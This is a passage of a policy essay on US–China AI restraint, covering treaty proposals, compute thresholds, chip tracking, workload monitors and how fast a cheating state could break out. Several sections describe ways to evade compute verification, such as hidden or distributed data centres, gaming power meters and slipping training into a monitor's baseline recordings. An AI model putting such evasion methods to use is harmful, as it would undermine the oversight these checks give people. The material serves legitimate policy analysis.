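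Joint facilities also need someone to decide which large runs go ahead. If both states must approve each run, either can block a model that the other wants for medicine. If each state can approve its own runs, the inspectors can observe them but not stop them. The MIRI draft avoids the problem for now by banning runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, but it describes a globally monitored development project as one condition for lifting the ban, and that project would face the same question.

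### Where existing proposals fall

The US–China dialogue on AI leaves both countries in the open race. China's commerce ministry said a first exchange took place during trade talks in September 2026 (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After the summit later that month, the two governments issued similar statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). Both promised to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House statement used "super intelligence", its term for AI in general, while the Chinese statement used "AI". The next exchange was due by November, as Berkowitz (2026) also reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

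In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, quotes him directly in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he planned to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, around President Trump's third meeting of the year with Xi Jinping. Both reports predate that meeting, so they give its aims but not its results.

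None of this limits a training run or a reserve. The incident channel is a first step toward outside inspection, though it carries only what the reporting side chooses to send. It would be most useful after an accident, because a state whose agents had attacked a foreign network by mistake could quickly say so, and a warning sent before the victim complained would be easier to believe. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that an agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely reason to use it. He adds that each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents, and then the two would have to agree on how serious an incident must be.

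The White House Accord of September 2026 is also compatible with the open race. Six American technology companies signed it. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord is voluntary, and no Chinese company or official has joined it. An auditor who checks OpenAI's controls may make its models safer, but the audit won't reassure the Chinese government unless the findings reach Beijing.

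Two proposals come closest to restraint with reserves. One is "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 2026 signed by more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Reece (2026) also quotes their statement that society may need "the option to buy time". The signatories wanted neither a stop nor a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, read it as a request to prepare for coordination later. The letter would therefore leave both states racing while experts built the tools for restraint. But an option to slow down that leaves every chip in place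 is a large part of what the second step requires.

The other is a three-part plan from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Their governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time well.

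Amodei's restraint is less symmetrical than the second step. He wants the United States to keep its lead, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the restrictions he supports on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. China would then hold back with a smaller reserve than the United States. In the ladder's terms, Beijing would give up its chance to catch up in return for an American promise to go slower.

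*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) added Amodei's proposal for US legislation with "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever better AI. Such a law would move American companies toward the parity step, but only on research automation. Amodei also called a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might reach powerful AI first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz takes this to mean an American pause that China does not join, and wishes Amodei would say whether he would want a pause that included everybody. The answer would show whether Amodei objects to any general pause or only to the US pausing without China.

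Mowshowitz also writes that the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access they promised, since they have intellectual property to protect. Both lower steps need a rival's inspectors, and if a company hesitates to show its secrets to evaluators it invited, a government will hesitate far more to show its own to those inspectors.

The MIRI draft is closest to joint supervision but stricter. It would require approval and monitoring for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and ban larger ones. It would also restrict research into better AI methods, whether people or machines do it.

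But the draft belongs near the top of the ladder on cyber access. As a last resort, it lets a party sabotage another state's AI project through cyber operations, seize its chips or attack its facilities with military force, and the other parties agree not to treat this as aggression. Signatories would give up the means to build a superintelligence while keeping the ability to attack one another's data centers, which is closer to MAIM than to non-offensive defense. Scher and colleagues think the threat is necessary to make the ban hold.

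Scher and colleagues outline a six-stage route to their treaty as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. The early stages consist of declarations, hotlines, confidential disclosures and advance notice of large training runs. The full ban follows a period of negotiation and testing, and the two states do not stop at parity at any stage.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a system that would block training runs above a critical size, either by controlling the supply of chips or by making large clusters depend on authorization. On the ladder, this amounts to joint supervision if both governments must give the authorization, and to restraint with reserves if each government can authorize its own clusters, since each could then lift the block whenever it likes.

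None of these proposals resembles the parity step, even though Soviet theorists seem to have preferred the third variant, perhaps partly because it let officers keep many of their tanks. Parity in AI has no such natural supporters. It would require the leader to give up its lead, which Amodei does not want, and MIRI would object that both states could go on training powerful models.

### Would restraint only move the race?

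Restraint with reserves limits the models a state trains but not its capacity to train them. If one state enlarged its reserve from 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the other would have the usual reasons to do the same, and both might end up spending as much as before. Companies would build many of the data centers anyway, because customers pay to use existing models.

The companies have a similar problem among themselves. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing agreement among AI developers that a slowdown may be necessary, but that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. A rule that lets every competitor keep its capacity to develop AI does not remove the fear of falling behind.

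A race in data centers is still less dangerous than a race in models. Large data centers take a long time to build and are visible from satellites, and a more capable model cannot get loose before the chips have been used to train it. The two states would also gain some of the time that Amodei wants. They could cap their reserves too, but that would already move them toward parity. The objection is therefore right about permanent restraint, but temporary restraint with an agreed end date could be worth having.

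### A threshold that weakens every year

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the amount needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep excluding the same models, a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 3 × 10²³ after one year and 10²³ after two. After a little more than four years, it would reach 10²², the level below which the MIRI draft requires no approval. A single new method can also produce roughly two years of progress at once. Scher and colleagues quote an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computing power required by a factor of 7.2.

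The trend may have sped up since. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. If the factor were ten a year instead of three, a threshold would fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in two years.

Scher and colleagues respond by restricting the research itself. A technical body would also test new models and could change the thresholds, subject to a veto by the treaty's Executive Council. Anthropic has suggested a milder remedy for American regulation. According to The Decoder, it wants regulators to review the criteria at least once a year and eventually to replace limits on computing power with limits on capability. This makes sense because people are worried about capability, but a developer can measure it reliably only after training the model. A treaty could also make its thresholds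 fall by a factor of three each year unless both states agree to keep them unchanged.

Each of these remedies works for a limited time. Scher and colleagues accept that if methods kept improving, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

This problem affects the parity step less, because that step compares two states with each other. Equal limits on computing power still produce roughly equal models if both states improve their methods at the same rate, but not if one finds a much better method and keeps it secret. That is a reason to keep research automation among the variables, even though it is easy to fake.

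### Who stands outside?

The two Cold War alliances owned nearly all the militarily important tanks in Central Europe, but the United States and China do not have comparable control over AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They expect the next developer to catch up within a couple of years if both countries paused without enforcing the pause elsewhere.

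They think a coalition led by the two countries could bring in nearly everyone else. It could offer security and access to AI infrastructure, threaten sanctions, and withhold chips, which only a few companies can make and which a frontier program needs by the thousand. This is a strong reply for new, very large training runs, because a country that cannot buy the chips cannot start one.

The reply is weaker for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained files for anyone to download. Scher and colleagues estimate that two of these models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which puts both above the proposed threshold. No treaty can recall the copies people have already downloaded. If a published model turned out to be dangerous, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which Scher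 and colleagues say would require more invasive measures. The United States and China could agree not to publish the weights of more capable models, and MIRI's team suggests that they start with common standards for the risk of biological and similar weapons.

Open-weight models are less of a problem for the two middle steps. They narrow the gap between states, which helps parity, and a state with a reserve can respond if a third country begins to catch up. Under joint supervision, each state would depend on the coalition to respond. A government that trusted its own chips more than the coalition might refuse to go below parity for this reason alone.

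### Why would the leader agree?

The leading state gives up the most at each step. Scher and colleagues say that their treaty would cede the American lead. Trump has little interest in that. According to the newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, he rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel covered by VOA that the United States has an advantage, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In that position, neither country has much reason to freeze things as they are.

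The leader may, however, welcome restraint that preserves its lead. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's own company is winning the race he wants to slow. China's Global Times made a similar complaint about competition between countries, calling Amodei's plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Both critics are right about the interests involved, though that does not make Amodei wrong about the danger. Their criticism suggests that a follower will accept restraint only if it leads to parity, and the leader must then decide whether to give up its lead in exchange for that restraint.

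Suppose the leader values winning the race at 100, losing it at 0 and parity at 60, and thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning. Racing is then worth 80, more than parity, so it races. Now add a 5 percent chance that the race causes a disaster, which the leader values at −500 whoever is ahead. Racing is then worth 0.95 × 80 − 0.05 × 500, or 51, and parity becomes the better choice. The numbers are invented, and parity would carry some risk of disaster too. Still, the example shows that the disagreement is about the size of the risk, because a leader has a selfish reason to descend only if it thinks there is a real chance of the technology escaping everyone's control.

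A lead is also worth less if it will not last. If the gap is about six months, the leader might do better to trade its lead now for limits on its rival than to keep it until it disappears.

Gorbachev's tank cuts are a precedent for the stronger side moving first. But the Soviet economy was failing, and few people in Moscow can have believed that those tanks would win the Cold War, whereas some people in Washington believe that AI will win them a similar contest.

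## How could each AI step be checked, and how quickly could it be reversed?

A government that slows its AI program will want to know whether its rival has slowed too, and to find out in time to respond if it hasn't. Most proposals for checking this start with AI chips, because a frontier training run needs thousands of them and only a few companies make them.

### Shavit's scheme of 2023

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed an early and detailed way to check how AI models are trained. At random moments, a chip's built-in software would save a fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The developer would record the data and settings behind every training run, so that inspectors could repeat parts of the run and see whether they produced the saved fingerprint. Governments would also track chips from the factory onward to stop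 anyone from stockpiling them secretly.

Inspectors would examine only a sample of chips. Shavit assumed that a chip saves a fingerprint about once every ten days, so a chip that spends 30 days on a forbidden run has a 95 percent chance of keeping evidence of it. If 1 percent of a country's chips took part, inspectors who examined about 240 chips at random would have a 90 percent chance of finding the run. If only 0.1 percent took part, they would need to examine about 2,400.

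Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could catch a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world within 30 days of its end. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021. Shavit assumed a world stock of 10 million chips, about half the current number. The largest runs have grown even faster than the stock, and larger runs are easier to catch because more chips carry traces of them. For 20 million chips and a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, his formula gives about 9,300 inspections a year, which ten inspectors could do.

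The scheme therefore faced bigger obstacles than sampling. Many chips already in use lack the security features it needs. Shavit also knew of no straightforward way for a chip to tell AI training from other heavy computation, such as climate modelling, so he would have had to exempt some chips. And a state that has finished its training run already has the model, even if inspectors catch it 30 days later. To address this, Shavit proposed setting the threshold well below the size of training run that worries people and sampling continuously.

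### Six layers and a weakest point

Later work combines several kinds of check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into four questions: whether the developer did the work it declared, whether that work followed the rules, whether the known chips also did undeclared work, and whether there are chips that nobody declared. A state that wants to cheat will look for the question inspectors are worst at answering, so excellent sensors in one data center achieve little if the state can hide another.

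Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checks, and say governments could in principle use any one of them to answer all four questions. The layers are security features in the chips, devices that record traffic between chips, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. They treat satellite images and ordinary inspections as supplements, because a determined state could get around them. The table groups the checks by how governments would probably organize them.

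| Check | What it can detect | What it misses | Does it work today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared data centers and chip inventories | Gaps between what owners declare and what factories sold | Chips that changed hands without a record | Partly; no international inventory exists |
| Satellite and power observation | Large data centers | Small or disguised sites, and what any site computes | Yes, for large sites |
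| Records of how chips were used | Hidden training on known chips | Chips elsewhere, and well-forged records | Only in early tests |
| On-site inspectors | Missing or altered chips, hidden rooms | Undeclared sites, and most of what a running chip does | The methods exist; no AI agreement uses them |
| Embedded evaluators | Dangerous capabilities, automated research | Projects the company conceals from them | Partly, inside some US companies |
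| Whistleblower channels | Anything that staff know and are willing to report | Small, loyal teams | Governments could start soon; reliability unknown |

### Finding the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that the research group Epoch AI has used public sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI has located the facilities housing only 15 percent of the chips, but it looked only for the largest sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for. In the unlikely case that one state held all of these, it could finish a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks.

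New chips are easier to track because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the advanced ones, and three firms make the special memory they need. Tracking every chip from these factories would keep a state from adding to a hidden stock, but it would not reveal the chips already hidden.

Satellite images help with those, down to a certain size. A site with 10,000 H100 chips uses about 10 MW and needs cooling equipment that looks too large for the building. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, an image classifier found every data center above 10 MW and missed every smaller one, though the sample included only four of those. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter container. Even for large sites, Epoch's estimates of capacity can be wrong by a factor of two, according to TechSpot, because they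 depend on how fast the cooling fans run.

Electricity use is harder to hide than a building. Scher and colleagues compare a data center with hundreds of thousands of chips to a small city, and say its transmission lines would be visible from space. They also expect states to share electricity data more readily than other intelligence. But Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, and some naval reactors can generate that much. They think a state might be able to power a large hidden site without using the public grid.

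Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, although the larger size would be difficult to conceal. They concede that their figure of 10,000 rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

### Seeing what the chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to know what the chips are computing, and the simplest source is the owner's records. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want AI companies to log all their chip-hours and publish how much goes into making models more capable. They argue that their basic method would not withstand serious cheating, but extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. In a fleet of a million chips, that is about 60,000 chips, enough to finish a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in eight months.

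Power meters give inspectors evidence that an owner cannot fake just by writing a false report. However, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that meters alone only weakly limit hidden computation. The energy a chip needs for each operation depends on its voltage, the data and the number format, all of which the operator controls. An operator can therefore do the declared work with less energy and use the energy saved for something else. Inspectors can leave less room for this by repeating some of the declared work and measuring the energy it takes.

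A more detailed signal may reveal the type of work, even if it can't establish the amount. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one AI chip and trained a monitor to recognize permitted work, which required no examples of cheating. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training that he had hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds. Earlier classifiers that learned to recognize training directly were 97 or 98 percent accurate in ordinary conditions, but one detected only 43 percent of training that was disguised in an unfamiliar way.

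The monitor's weak point is the recording of permitted work it learns from. When Kimpson slipped about 90 seconds of training into the half hour of recordings that set the alarm level, the monitor missed one kind of hidden training completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong. It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for alarms that occur on many chips at once. The experiment used one chip and a small model, so its results may not hold in a data center whose operator is studying the monitor to defeat it.

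*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops another option, recording a whole cluster's traffic with the outside world. Devices that capture traffic between individual chips would reveal more, but Baker and colleagues expect the strongest versions to require redesigned hardware.

None of this equipment is ready for a treaty. In August 2026, *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) described a small group of engineers still working on it. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, calls for more research and testing. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David [in Somerville], 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-expert, argues that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean switching data centers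 off, with inspectors and satellites to confirm it, and that better tools would let the owners switch them back on. This makes sense, because it is much easier to check that a chip is off than to check what it is doing.

### Inspectors, evaluators and whistleblowers

Inspectors can compare serial numbers with the inventory, look for hidden rooms and check the seals on cameras. How often they may visit is both a political and a technical question. According to War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative*, in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a proposed ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors might also spy. The talks failed, and the treaty the two governments signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

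War on the Rocks suggests that Washington and Beijing might more easily agree to warn each other of large training runs than to limit them. Warnings would reduce surprise and require each side to disclose fewer secrets. Restraint with reserves requires both advance notice and a ceiling on training runs, and such an agreement would provide only the notice.

Embedded evaluators can learn what an unfinished model can do and how much research it carries out alone, which a chip inventory cannot show. Amodei's version, which includes continuing access to training, is a proposal rather than US regulation, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. Chinese regulators may inspect training data and algorithms, but Chinese rules give no outside evaluator a continuing place inside a laboratory. The US government's testing center, CAISI, has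 carried out about 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul, in *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech*. Beijing would have to trust an American agency's results, so such tests do little to verify an agreement between the two countries.

Whistleblowing requires no new technology. Baker and colleagues suggest regular private meetings between staff and inspectors, anonymous reporting and financial rewards, with a narrow list of topics to protect other secrets. They count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If 287 people were involved in a violation and each had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would do so would be 94 percent. With 20 people it would be 18 percent, and a state would also choose those 20 for their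 loyalty. As AI systems take over more of the research, a secret project will need fewer people, so whistleblowing will become a weaker check.

### How long would a breakout take?

The following figures are illustrative. The duration of a training run is its size divided by the computing speed actually available:

time = run size ÷ (number of chips × speed per chip × share of that speed in use).

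A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 145 days on 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40 percent of that speed. On 10,000 chips it takes about four years. If better methods can produce an equally capable model with a third of the computation, the times fall to about 48 days and 16 months.

Companies rarely publish the size of their training runs. Epoch AI has estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, which came out in 2025, and newer models may well have needed more. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Efficiency therefore grows by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 a year. The table shows how long a hidden site with 10,000 chips would need to match a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.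 It also includes a hypothetical factor of ten, because the paper's data stop in 2023, before AI systems did much AI research.

| Efficiency growth per year | Run starting now | Run starting in one year | Run starting in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 1,447 days | 804 days | 447 days |
| 3 times | 1,447 days | 482 days | 161 days |
| 5.3 times | 1,447 days | 273 days | 52 days |
| 10 times | 1,447 days | 145 days | 14 days |

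Within two years, the same hidden site could need anywhere from 15 months to two weeks to finish the training run, depending on how fast efficiency grows. A yearly inspection would probably be frequent enough to catch a 15-month run but useless against a two-week one. The table also suggests that a cheating state could finish sooner by delaying its start. If efficiency tripled every year, a state that waited 16 months and then trained for 11 would finish in 27 months instead of 48. Its chips could sit unused during the wait, producing no heat or power draw that anyone could detect.

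The threshold matters just as much. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals with strict limits on training, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. At 40 percent use, 10,000 hidden chips would reach the upper limit in eight years and the lower one in three days. Even the hundred chips in a container would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under ten months. A low limit therefore requires much better detection than a high one. But missing a small violation is also less serious, since anyone can already download models that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

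### Can detection and response be faster?

A limit on AI, like a limit on armies, protects an honest state only if reversing the limit takes longer than detecting the reversal and responding to it. Otherwise, a cheating state can finish its model before anyone can act, and the honest state, having held back, would have done better to keep racing.

To compare the steps, suppose a state secretly begins a run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the ceiling under both restraint with reserves and parity. Inspectors notice after 10 days, governments argue about the findings for another 20, and the response takes another 30 to have an effect, for a total of 60 days. The reconversion times follow from the reserves set for each step, except that the hidden site again runs at 40 percent utilization.

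| Step | How the state breaks out | Reconversion time | Does the response arrive in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open race | It has no limit to break | None | There is nothing to enforce |
| Restraint with reserves | It uses its reserve | 18 days | No, 42 days late |
| Parity | It uses its smaller reserve | 90 days | Yes, 30 days early |
| Joint supervision | It seizes joint facilities with as many chips as under parity | 90 days | Yes, 40 days early, since everyone notices at once |
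| Joint supervision | It trains on 10,000 hidden chips | About 16 years | Yes, if anyone ever finds the site |

Restraint with reserves fails this test and has to rely on the threat of a matching run. The honest state takes 30 days to notice the cheating and decide to respond. Its run then takes 18 days, as the cheat's did, so it finishes 30 days later than the cheat. Better detection could shorten this lead but not remove it. Whether the step is worth having therefore depends on how much harm a state could do with a month's lead.

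Parity passes narrowly. If governments argued for 50 days instead of 20, the response would arrive exactly when the run finished. If the reserve stayed the same, a threefold gain in efficiency would also cut the reconversion time to 30 days, so the two states would have to keep lowering both the ceiling and the reserve.

Sensors like Kimpson's might cut the time needed to notice a violation from 10 days to a few hours, but governments would still argue about what the sensors had found. In 1945 Japan had evidence of the Soviet build-up along Manchuria's borders and still misjudged it. Baker and colleagues suggest ways to handle ambiguous findings, from asking for clarification to temporarily pausing the suspect cluster. Governments could agree in advance that an unexplained alarm triggers the pause automatically, so that training stops while they argue. This would work only for known data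 centers whose owners obeyed.

Baker and colleagues also list sanctions, export controls and, at the extreme, cyber or military attack as responses. Sanctions could take months to hurt, and export controls don't affect chips a state already has. Probably only an attack would be fast enough to stop an 18-day run, which is a strong argument for smaller reserves.

### What a count of chips misses

A state that stole a finished model wouldn't have to train one, so its reconversion time could shrink from months to the time it takes to copy the files. A 2025 report described in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* found that neither AI laboratories nor their data centers could keep a capable government from stealing model weights. Joint supervision would be especially exposed to theft, because the most capable models would sit in facilities where both states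 had staff.

The checks can leak secrets. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that attackers can infer encryption keys from a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions, the kinds of signal inspectors want to record. Baker and colleagues propose sending the sensor readings to a small computer that both sides have examined and that releases only whether the check passed. That would help, but nobody has yet built such a system and tested it against a hostile government.

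A secret improvement in methods would not show up in an inventory either. Evaluators might notice that a model is better than its training run should allow, or researchers might disclose the improvement. Baker and colleagues doubt that anyone can prevent violations indefinitely as chips and methods improve. They see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced models while societies prepare defenses against what those models can do. If the defenses need more time, they suggest limiting chip production.

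Developers can also spread a training run over many places. A hundred sites with 1,000 chips each would have the same computing power as the 100,000-chip cluster above, yet satellite images would probably not reveal any of them. If slow connections between the sites halved the efficiency, the run would take 290 days instead of 145. A government might accept that delay in return for secrecy. Tracking chips from the factory works better than looking for buildings in this case, because it doesn't depend on how many buildings the chips end up in.

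Limits on training also leave out the computation used to run a finished model. A developer can often get better answers by letting a model work longer on a problem or by running thousands of copies at once. Under parity, chips that can run models but not train large ones would allow this by design. If one of two states with equal training limits had ten times as many chips for running models, their models could differ greatly in what they accomplish. Logs like those Dean and Larsen propose would at least record how many chip-hours each use took.

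Counting chips cannot verify every promise about AI. In November 2026, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions that involve AI, but neither government explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Even a complete count of both countries' chips would not show whether an officer had to approve a strike, or how long the officer had to think about it.
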